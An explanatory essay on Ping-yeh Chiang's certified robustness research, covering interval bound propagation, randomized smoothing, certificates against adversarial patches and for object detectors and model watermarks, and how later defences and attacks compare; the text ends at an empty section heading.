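# Ping-yeh Chiang's certified robustness work: what it offers AI safety and what it lacks

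## Why certificates were proposed and how they are computed

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that seeks mathematical proof that a model's answer will not change when someone tampers with its input. It addresses a problem that dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes, give a wrong answer. An input altered on purpose to cause such an error is called an *adversarial example*. The alteration can also be visible, as with an *adversarial patch*, a small region of an image, such as the area a sticker would cover, whose pixels the attacker may set to any value.

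Ping-yeh Chiang co-wrote several early methods for producing such proofs. Chiang earned a PhD in computer science at the University of Maryland under Tom Goldstein, with the dissertation *Reliability of Machine Learning Models in the Real World* (2023). An undated University of Maryland page on Goldstein's research group lists Chiang as a research scientist at Tesla.

Any claim of robustness is relative to a *threat model*, the set of changes the defender assumes an attacker can make. One common threat model lets the attacker alter every pixel by at most a small amount ε. The patch threat model lets the attacker alter only the pixels inside the patch, but by any amount. A *certificate* is a proof, for one input or one model, that no attack within the threat model changes the result by more than a stated amount. For a classifier, this usually means the predicted class stays the same.

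*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Attack experiments give an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. If a model has certificates for 60 of 100 test images and the best known attack fools it on 30, its true accuracy under attack is between 60% and 70%. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) likewise describe attack and verification as estimates of the same quantity from opposite sides.

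### Two patch defences that failed

Researchers wanted the lower bound because the upper bound kept falling. When Chiang began work on patches, there were two published defences against them. Both were *empirical defences*, supported only by tests against the attacks tried so far. Digital Watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018 (and which is unrelated to the ownership watermarks in Chiang's later work), measures how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's error, then masks out dense clusters of influential pixels. Local Gradient Smoothing, which Muzammal Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2019, dims each pixel according to how sharply values change around it, because values inside a patch tend to jump sharply from one pixel to the next.

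In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked both defences on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their patches measured 42×42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and could only go in the corners. They used a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the patch in the direction that increases the classifier's error. When the attack didn't account for the defence, accuracy was 78% with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% with Digital Watermarking, close to the published results.

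The team then let the attacker take the defence into account. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they worked backwards through the smoothing step to calculate how to adjust the pixels. The masking step in Digital Watermarking does not allow this, so they applied it as normal but treated it as changing nothing when working backwards from the error to the pixels. Accuracy fell to 14% for Local Gradient Smoothing and 13% for Digital Watermarking, and to 3% and 5% with 60×60 patches. The attacker was still weak, since a patch in the corner usually leaves the main object in view.

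Defences against other attacks have a similar history. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence, evaded ten detection methods in early work by Carlini and Wagner, then seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, then all thirteen in a later evaluation. Some empirical defences hold up. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested patch defences and found that adaptive attacks left one largely unaffected but substantially weakened others.

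Even so, a defence that has survived every attack so far may have a flaw that nobody has found. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They took an image of a handwritten eight and ran a strong attack for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same threat model found an image that the network classified as a two.

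### Interval bound propagation

An exhaustive search that finds no successful attack proves that none exists, and complete verifiers do the equivalent of such a search. Li and colleagues note that the task is NP-complete, and these verifiers are slow, with running times that can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The faster alternative is to overestimate what the attacker can achieve and check whether even that would be too little to change the network's answer. A certificate obtained this way is valid, but a failure to obtain one can mean either that the input is vulnerable or that the estimate was too pessimistic.

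Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method of this kind, and Gowal and colleagues, then at DeepMind, made it practical for training. It works layer by layer, computing a range that contains every value the network can take under the threat model. It starts with a range for each pixel. If the attacker may shift every pixel by up to ε, the range runs from ε below the original value to ε above it.

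The ranges then pass through the layers of the network. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. It is convenient to describe each range by its centre μ, the midpoint, and its radius r, half the width. The rule for a linear layer is

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out of the radius because an attacker who wants the largest output raises the inputs that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, so every weight adds to the spread.

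For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and no added constant. Its first input can take any value in [0, 1], like a pixel under a patch, and its second is fixed at 0.6, like a pixel outside it. The input ranges have centres 0.5 and 0.6 and radii 0.5 and 0. The output range has centre 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4 and radius 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1, so it is [−0.6, 1.4].

Most image classifiers apply the ReLU between linear layers, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so applying the function to the two ends of the input range gives the two ends of the output range. For example, [−0.6, 1.4] becomes [0, 1.4].

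The network's final layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For each rival class, the margin test takes the lowest score the true class could receive and subtracts the highest score the rival could receive. If this worst-case margin is positive for every rival, no attack within the threat model can change the prediction.

However, the lowest score of one class and the highest score of another may never occur together, so the method loses precision. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as a separate quantity. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simple example: for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives x − x the range [−1, 1], although the true answer is always 0.

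The same error can prevent a network from getting a certificate. Suppose the output h of the neuron above feeds two class scores, h + 1 for the true class and h for a rival. The true class always wins by exactly 1. But the computed ranges of the two scores are [1, 2.4] and [0, 1.4], so the worst-case margin is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and the test fails. Gowal and colleagues avoid the error at this step by merging the final subtraction with the last linear layer before they compute the bounds. In the example, (h + 1) − h then simplifies to 1 and the test passes. Chiang and colleagues adopted the same method.

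Merging does not tighten the bounds for the layers before the last. As *InTAct* (2025) explains, interval bounds are exact for a single linear layer in which each input appears once, so the range [−0.6, 1.4] contains no slack. Slack appears when a later layer combines neurons that depend on the same inputs, because the ranges don't record that dependence. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the slack then grows from layer to layer.

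Some limits of interval analysis cannot be fixed. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any ReLU network that classifies three points on a line, there is a valid robustness requirement that interval analysis cannot prove. Their result for networks with one hidden layer applies to nine points spaced two units apart with alternating labels, where each label must hold within half a unit of its point. Interval analysis cannot prove that any network with one hidden layer meets this requirement, although some do.

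Training makes the method workable in practice. Gowal and colleagues compute the training loss from the worst-case scores, with the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound, so that training widens the network's worst-case margin. Chiang and colleagues train on the worst-case margins directly. This kind of training is unstable unless ε starts at zero and rises slowly, and Gowal and colleagues also mix in the ordinary loss on unaltered images. Chiang and colleagues left it out because it did not improve their certificates.

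Computing the bounds takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per round of training for a small network, against 1.5 seconds for standard training and two minutes for a rival certified method. The bounds are often too loose to prove anything useful about an arbitrary network, but they are much tighter for networks trained to suit IBP. For such networks on MNIST with ε = 0.1, IBP alone put the error rate under attack at no more than 2.92%, and a far slower and more precise solver lowered that figure only to 2.23%. The gap was wider on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where IBP gave 55.88% and the slower solver 49.98%.

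Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best certified training methods are still based on IBP. They add that the resulting networks generally have far lower *clean accuracy* (accuracy on unattacked inputs) than conventionally trained ones.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains certificates without following the arithmetic inside the network, so it works with networks of any size or design. Two earlier papers proved guarantees for it, but both understated its robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit for Gaussian noise.

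The method works with any base classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common class. This majority vote is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to the vote, whatever the base classifier does on a single image. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it still overlaps heavily with the original distribution and the share of votes for each class cannot change much.

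The size of the change here is its *L2 distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier gives the winning class on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then the vote stays the same for every change with an L2 distance below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32. A vote of 99% would raise the radius to about 0.58, and an even split would reduce it to zero.

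Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the worst case among all base classifiers that give the winning class on a share p of the noisy copies. The classifier that loses the most votes when the image shifts by a given change δ is one that splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point and ‖δ‖ is the L2 distance. In the example, a change of size 0.2 lowers the guaranteed share from 90% to about 68%, and a change of size 0.32 lowers it to 50%. Since the base classifier could have this flat boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

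A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, even for base classifiers trained on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues' were. Their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy dropped to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time.

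For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to find a value that p very probably exceeds. If that value is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it reports a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is wrong. Sampling also limits the radius, which cannot go much beyond four times σ (about 1 in the example) even if all 100,000 copies agree.

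The guarantee is therefore statistical, whereas IBP's is deterministic. If IBP yields a certificate, no successful attack exists within the threat model, barring rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

IBP and Gaussian smoothing also suit different attackers. Turning just ten black pixels white moves an image by an L2 distance of more than 3, so a certificate from Gaussian smoothing offers little protection against a patch attack. Chiang's patch certificates use IBP, and the later ones, for object detectors and for watermarks in a model's weights, use smoothing.

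## What Chiang's certificates for patches, detectors and watermarks prove

### Patches on image classifiers

A patch certificate proves that a classifier's prediction stays the same wherever an attacker puts one square patch of a stated size, even over the main object, and whatever the patch shows. Chiang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network completely. The attacker may leave some pixels inside the square unchanged, so the proof covers a patch of any shape that fits inside it.

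For a single patch position, IBP applies directly, because each pixel under the patch has the range [0, 1] and every other pixel has a fixed value. But the defender doesn't know the position. One set of ranges for all positions would have to give every pixel the range [0, 1], since the patch could cover any pixel, and those ranges would be the same for every image.

The team therefore computes the bounds separately for each patch position. An n×n patch has (m − n + 1)² possible positions on an m×m-pixel image, so a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 28² = 784. For each rival class, the team takes the smallest worst-case margin across all positions, and it certifies the image only if all these margins are positive.

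Training on every position requires hundreds of passes through the network for each image, which was too much computation for larger networks. The team proposed two shortcuts. *Random-patch training* computes the bounds at a few randomly chosen positions and takes the smallest margins among them. Most of this computation is wasted, because only the worst position for each class affects the result, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

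*Guided-patch training* searches for those worst positions. A second network, a U-Net, predicts the margin for every position and class from the image. The team uses these predictions to sample a position for each class, computes the actual bounds there, and trains the classifier on them. It also trains the U-Net, using the gap between the predicted and actual margins.

Neither shortcut weakens the proof. When the team certifies a test image, it checks every position, however the network was trained. The shortcuts only affect how many images pass. The results for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 were:

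| Network | Positions per image in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | all 784 | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Smaller | 1 random | 42.7% | 11.0% |
| Smaller | 10 random | 38.4% | 21.9% |
| Smaller | 10 guided | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| Larger | 20 random | 47.8% | 30.3% |

On the smaller network, training on all patch positions gave the most certificates. But the shortcuts made it possible to train the larger network, which classified more unattacked images correctly and had more certificates. It still misclassified more than half of the unattacked images, and about a third of those it got right had no certificate against a 5×5 patch, which covers about 2.4% of the image.

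Smaller patches and simpler images gave higher scores. With 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10, the larger network with guided training reached 51.9% certified accuracy and 65.8% clean accuracy. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best certified accuracy was 91.6% for 2×2 patches (with 98.5% clean accuracy) and 62.0% for 5×5 patches.

Real stickers are not always square, so the team tested other shapes on networks trained only on squares. Each shape needs its own set of bounds, because a line of 25 pixels, for example, does not fit inside a 5×5 square. On CIFAR-10 with 25 pixels, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 30.7% for parallelograms, 30.1% for diamonds, 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for rectangles, some of which had slightly more pixels. The paper calls this transfer surprisingly good, which fits the CIFAR-10 results better than those on MNIST, where certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for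 squares to 32.4% for lines of 25 pixels, which nearly span the 28-pixel image.

The paper also covers a stronger attacker, who may change any k pixels in the image. There are far too many combinations of pixels to check one by one, so the paper bounds the attack's effect on the first layer instead. No pixel's value can change by more than 1, so the output of a first-layer neuron can change by at most the sum of its k largest weights, ignoring minus signs. For a neuron with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and an attacker who may change two pixels, the limit is 3. Ordinary IBP then carries these bounds through the remaining layers.

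This bound is pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose a different set of k pixels for every neuron. With k = 10, it still gave a certified accuracy of 86.8% on MNIST and 25.6% on CIFAR-10. A smoothing method by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, which used a much larger network, reached 29.2% on MNIST and 45.0% on CIFAR-10.

### Boxes from object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a photograph. Each box has four coordinates, a class label and a score for how likely it is to contain an object. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) produced the first certificates for detectors. They cover an attacker who may change the whole image, but only by an L2 distance below ε = 0.36. If the attacker changed only one colour channel of one pixel, that limit would let them shift it by about a third of its range.

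Randomized smoothing, as Cohen and colleagues designed it, takes a vote between classes. A box coordinate is a number, so the obvious substitute for a vote is the average over the noisy copies. Averaging provides a guarantee, but usually a weak one. Suppose the left edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 600 pixels across the image, and its average is 300. Every copy could have given 300, or half could have given 0 and half 600, and the proof has to allow for the second case. At the team's noise level, σ = 0.25, it would guarantee only that an attacker cannot move the average below 45 or above 555.

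The team uses the median instead, the value that half of the outputs fall below. Their proof turns the coordinate back into a vote by setting a threshold t and having each noisy copy vote yes if its coordinate is at or below t, and no otherwise. Cohen and colleagues' limit on lost votes then applies. If the share of yes votes is p before an attack within distance ε, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) afterwards.

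In this case ε/σ = 0.36/0.25 = 1.44. Let t be the 92.5th percentile of the outputs for the original image, so that 92.5% of the answers are yes. Φ⁻¹(0.925) is also about 1.44, so after the attack at least Φ(0), or 50%, of the answers are still yes. At least half of the outputs are therefore still at or below t, so the median cannot have risen above it. By the same argument in the other direction, the median cannot fall below the 7.5th percentile. In general, the median after the attack lies between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs for the original image.

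The width of this range depends on how closely the noisy copies agree. If the 7.5th percentile for the left edge is 295 and the 92.5th is 305, the median stays between 295 and 305, even if the detector puts the edge on the other side of the picture in some of the remaining copies. The theorem holds for any numerical output, and *FS-IQA* (2025) reuses it to bound image-quality scores.

As with voting, the percentiles must be estimated from samples. The team runs the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of each image and chooses sample values that lie outside the true percentiles with 99.999% confidence. This makes the certified ranges slightly wider than the theorem requires.

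#### From a list of boxes to fixed coordinates

The theorem applies to one number at a time, but a detector returns a list with no fixed length or order. Suppose a photograph shows three cars, and the detector misses the first one on some noisy copies. The second car then moves into first place on the list. The median for first place would mix the coordinates of two different cars, and the range between its percentiles could stretch from one car to the other.

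The team uses three steps to keep each object in the same place on the list:

- *Sorting* puts the boxes in order of their position in the image. This usually worked better than ordering them by score.
- *Binning* splits the list by class label and by the cell of a 3×3 grid that contains the centre of the box. A dog that appears on only some copies then has no effect on the places reserved for cars. Empty places hold the value infinity, so that every list has the same length.
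- *Denoising* runs each noisy copy through a separate network that removes most of the noise before the detector sees the image. The proof allows this because it holds for any function of the noisy image, and a denoiser followed by a detector is one such function.

The class label becomes a fifth coordinate, and it counts as certified only if its upper and lower bounds are the same.

Each edge of a box now has a certified range. The team compares the box with the true box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. This ratio is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. It is lowest when every coordinate is at one end of its range, so the team checks those 16 combinations and passes the box if the lowest ratio is above 0.5. For example, suppose a predicted box of 100×100 pixels matches the true one exactly. If each edge can move by 10 pixels in either direction,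 the worst case is an 80×80 box, which scores 0.64 and passes. With 15 pixels of movement, the worst case is a 70×70 box, which scores 0.49 and fails.

#### Certified scores for detectors

The overall score, *average precision*, combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of true objects the detector finds). On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detector YOLOv3 scored 48.7%. Smoothing lowered this to about 32%, and the certified average precision was about 4.2%. All three steps helped. The certified figure was 1.2% with sorting by score and no bins, and 0.4% with the full method but no denoiser. Two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing but had certified figures below 2%.

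The 4.2% reflects weaknesses in both certified recall and certified precision. When the smoothed YOLOv3 reported only boxes with a score of at least 0.8, its recall was 20.9% and its certified recall 11.4%, so more than half of the objects it found kept an adequate box under any allowed attack. Precision fell much further, from 91.9% to a certified 29.7%. The team calculates certified precision by dividing by the largest number of boxes an attacker could make appear, and the proof often cannot rule out extra boxes in places that are normally empty.

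The certified figures also depend heavily on ε. In a test on 500 images, Chiang and colleagues measured a certified precision of 63% and a certified recall of 13% at ε = 0.10, where the median stays roughly between the 34th and 66th percentiles. At ε = 0.50, where the range widens to about the 2nd to 98th percentiles, certified precision fell to 16% and certified recall to 7%.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Detection as Regression* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the certification rates were too low for practical use, as the paper acknowledged. The paper's main achievement was to obtain any certificates at all for detectors without retraining them.

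### Ownership watermarks in a model's weights

Chiang has also worked on proofs about things other than altered images. He was joint first author of *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), which used integer programming, an exact search method, to bound how much a bidder could gain by lying to a neural network that runs an auction. Each bound applies to one set of true valuations.

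The watermark certificate concerns stolen models. A *model watermark* is a hidden behaviour that the owner trains into a model to recognise copies later. The owner prepares a *trigger set* of unusual images with labels chosen in advance, and trains the model to give those labels. If a suspect model gives the same labels, that is evidence of theft. A thief will therefore try to change the model's weights until it stops giving those labels but still works on ordinary images.

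*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), by joint first authors Arpit Bansal and Chiang and their colleagues, proves a limit on what changes to a watermarked network's weights can achieve. In the paper's threat model, the attacker has the original weights and can move them in any direction, up to a total L2 distance of ε. The trigger images stay the same.

The proof applies the median theorem to a function whose input is the full list of weights and whose output is the model's accuracy on the trigger set. To check a model, the owner makes many copies, adds random noise to the weights of each, measures their trigger-set accuracies and takes the median. Only the lower bound matters, because an attacker who wants to remove the watermark has no reason to raise that accuracy. For any change to the weights smaller than ε, the median stays at or above the percentile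 Φ(−ε/σ) of the accuracies measured on noisy copies of the original model.

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, this is about the 16th percentile, so a certified accuracy of 51% at that radius means roughly 84% of the noisy copies recognised at least 51% of the triggers. The team estimated the percentile from 10,000 noisy copies.

An ordinary watermark might not survive so much noise, so the team trains the model to keep it. Training alternates between normal images and trigger images. For the trigger images, the team adds noise to the weights before calculating how to adjust them. The noise rises from a low level to σ = 1 in 20 steps, with 100 random draws at each step. Adding all the noise at once made training unstable. The first five passes through the data use no triggers, which recovers some of the accuracy on normal images lost to the watermark.

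The team tried three kinds of trigger: images with text printed over them ("embedded content"), images with added noise, and images from an unrelated dataset. The table shows the certified results for embedded content on CIFAR-10. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the team moved the weights by the same distance to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary test images as much as possible.

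| L2 radius | Certified trigger-set accuracy | Test accuracy after a damaging change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 85.8% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 56.1% |

The other two kinds of trigger gave similar results on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the certificates reached only smaller radii, and certified trigger-set accuracy for embedded content was 47% at radius 0.6 and 0% at radius 1.0. The watermark lowered the CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. More noise gave a larger certified radius but reduced test accuracy further. With σ = 1.2, certified trigger-set accuracy rose to 98% at radius 1.0 and 74% at radius 1.2, while test accuracy fell to 84.2%.

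The damage experiment was meant to show which radii are worth certifying. At a radius of 1.8, test accuracy dropped to 8.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes. This shows that some changes of that size ruin the model, but a thief would look for changes that remove the watermark and leave the model working, and those may be much larger. Bansal and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a certificate for a larger radius would be meaningless.

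To use the certificate, the owner also needs access to the suspect model's weights to add noise to them. If a thief keeps the weights private and offers the model only as an online service, the owner can still send it the trigger images and count the expected answers, but the proof does not cover that count.

The proof also does not establish who owns a model. It guarantees that trigger-set accuracy stays high after small changes to the weights, but Bansal and colleagues separately assume that a model somebody else built would score low. For that to hold, the trigger labels need to be wrong or meaningless, such as "cat" for pictures of dogs, because an honest competitor's model could also pass a test with correct labels.

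## What attacks, costs and physical conditions show about the guarantees

### Cost, and how later defences reached ImageNet

For patch certificates, the main obstacle was training time. On their smaller networks, Chiang and colleagues needed 45.8 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics card) to train on every position of a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.7 for ten guided positions and 0.8 for ten random ones. Their larger network took 15.4 hours with a shortcut, but training it on every position would have taken almost 15 days, which was beyond the team's budget.

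Certification has to check every possible patch position, and larger images have many more of them. A patch that covers 2% of a 224×224 ImageNet photograph is about 32 pixels wide and has 193² = 37,249 possible positions, compared with 784 for a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10. The team thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

Each prediction with the detector certificate takes 2,000 runs of the detector, so a camera recording 30 frames a second would need 60,000 runs a second.

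Later patch defences reached ImageNet by giving up IBP. They hide parts of the image and compare the classifier's answers. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) classifies one piece of the image at a time and takes a vote. For example, if the pieces are vertical strips four pixels wide, one starting at each of the 32 columns of a CIFAR-10 image, a patch five pixels wide touches 8 strips. At worst, the patch moves those 8 votes from the true class to a rival, which narrows the lead by 16, so any lead of more than 16 votes proves that the patch cannot change the result. The method certified up to 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches, with 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy for the best IBP network.

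PatchGuard, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2021, also relies on small regions of the image, but ignores some neighbouring regions when it counts the evidence for a class. It performs poorly against large patches. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, found that PatchGuard certified no ImageNet images against 96×96 patches, even for the weaker guarantee that the true class stays among the top k answers. Their method calculates more precisely how many votes an attacker would need, and it certified up to 57.3% of images for that weaker guarantee.

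The later *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) takes a different approach and works with any image classifier. It uses square masks, such as 36 in a 6×6 grid, spaced so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it lies. To certify an unattacked image, the defender covers it with each mask alone and with every pair of masks (666 combinations for 36 masks), and checks that the classifier gives the right class every time.

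Suppose an attacker now adds a patch to that image. With a mask that hides the patch, the classifier gives the true class, whatever second mask is added. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong answer, but adding the mask that hides the patch restores the true class. So only the true answer can stay the same under every second mask. If all 36 one-mask answers agree, the defence returns that answer. Otherwise it tests each minority answer with every second mask and returns one that never changes. If every minority answer changes under some second mask, it returns the majority answer.

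*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version with a single round of masks and compares it with the earlier defences on ImageNet. The table shows certified accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers, and clean accuracy for the 2% setting.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
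| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

The vision transformer used in the last two rows, a modern network design, scores 84.8% with no defence. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% and CertMask 96.4%. Part of the improvement over Chiang's 30.3% comes from these much stronger classifiers, which IBP could not have handled.

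The CertMask figures are less reliable than the others. In these tests, six masks hide the patch wherever it lies. If the masked copies disagree, the defence returns the class that appears exactly six times, or the majority class if no class does. But if the classifier also gets a seventh copy right, the true class appears seven times, and a wrong class can win the majority. An attacker might also make a wrong class appear exactly six times. Lyu and colleagues prove that enough masks cover the patch, but this doesn't rule out either case, as PatchCleanser's second round of masks does.

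CertMask does not clearly need less computation than PatchCleanser either. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number, but CertMask uses far more masks. The paper's formula gives about 1,200 masks for a 2% patch on ImageNet, compared with 666 mask combinations for PatchCleanser with 36 masks.

### How loose the bounds are

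The low certified accuracy of Chiang's patch classifiers came mainly from the models themselves, not from loose proofs. With 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, IBP networks averaged 33.9% accuracy on unattacked images and 29.1% under a standard attack, with a certified accuracy of 24.9%. The attacked and certified accuracies differ by only about four percentage points, and the gap was no wider in the other settings Chiang and colleagues tested. Networks trained without a defence reached 66.5% on unattacked images, so certified training roughly halved accuracy even when there was no attack.

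The certified defence still did better than the empirical ones. In the same setting, IBP guaranteed 24.9% accuracy, while attacks designed around the empirical defences cut Local Gradient Smoothing to 0.5% and Digital Watermarking to 15.6%.

The object detector's certificate seems to be loose. Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation, an early attack on how detectors label objects, and recall fell by only 1.1%. The certificate allowed recall to fall by almost half at the strictest score threshold. The team concluded that the detector's true robustness was probably much higher than the certified figure.

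That is plausible, but one attack cannot prove it. The attack took 20 steps and used only five noisy copies at a time to calculate how to change the image, while the detector's answer depends on 2,000, so a stronger attack might do more damage. The published result also covers only recall, whereas the certificate was weakest on precision.

### Attacks outside the threat model

The detector's threat model is very narrow, because the certificate covers only L2 distances below 0.36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three colour channels by 1 each, an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. A change of 0.36 spread evenly over a 416×416 colour image would alter each value by about 0.0005, roughly an eighth of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

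Patch certificates allow much larger changes, but usually only in one patch of a known size. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two recent defences could not certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or more.

The watermark certificate covers only small changes to a model's weights, and ordinary training soon makes larger ones. Bansal and colleagues simulated a thief who fine-tunes the stolen model by training it further on new labelled images. On CIFAR-10, even with a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the weights moved by an L2 distance of 2.85 in the first pass through the data. The certificate was useful only up to a distance of about 1.2.

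Moving the weights outside the certified radius did not necessarily remove the watermark. The team also tried distillation, in which the thief trains the stolen model on its own answers to unlabelled images. The table shows trigger-set accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 passes through the data. The "median check" adds noise to the weights, as the certificate requires, and the "plain check" sends the trigger images to the model without adding noise. The last column is for a watermark trained without noise.

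| Attack | Median check | Plain check | Plain check, ordinary watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, low learning rate | 100% | 9.4% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 100% | 10.9% | 14.1% |
| Distillation | 100% | 81.3% | 29.7% |
| Distillation with regularisation | 0% | 27.0% | 8.0% |

Regularisation, which here means an extra penalty on the weights during training, completely removed the watermark on all three datasets tested, according to the median check. Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate did the same on the CIFAR-100 dataset.

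The 100% scores should also be read with some caution. After fine-tuning, the same model scored 100% on the median check and about 10% on the plain check. The trigger images in this test all share one label, so noisy copies of the model that gave that label to almost any image would also score 100%. To rule this out, the owner would need to run the median check on models that never had the watermark. The plain check is the only one available when a thief keeps the weights private, and after fine-tuning it did slightly worse for this watermark than for the ordinary one.

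#### Certificates on altered images

An attacker who ignores the distance limit can also obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but smooth changes to images, mostly to their shading, while keeping the images natural-looking. The classifier assigned the wrong class and certified it. The certificate was technically correct, because it proved only that small further changes would not alter the answer.

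The attack succeeded against Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers on every image tried, except those for which the classifier gave no answer. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for the originals, so a large radius does not indicate that the answer is right. The effect was weaker on ImageNet, where the altered images had smaller radii than the originals at the two higher noise levels.

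Certificates can even help an attacker, because a successful change must be larger than the certified radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

Masking defences such as PatchCleanser certify unattacked images in advance, guaranteeing that the defence will still return the right class if someone adds a patch later. But a user who receives an image doesn't know whether it already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch fools the underlying classifier on a certified image, these defences can never certify the patched version, so the user gets the right answer without proof that it is right.

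MRCert fixes this by testing combinations of up to four masks, on the assumption that each input contains at most one patch. It returned the right class with a certificate for 35.1% of ImageNet images whose 16×16 patches had fooled the underlying classifier. The tradeoff is that it certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser: 57.8% versus 63.5% for 16×16 patches, and 39.5% versus 53.4% for 32×32 patches. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

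### Rounding errors in certified networks

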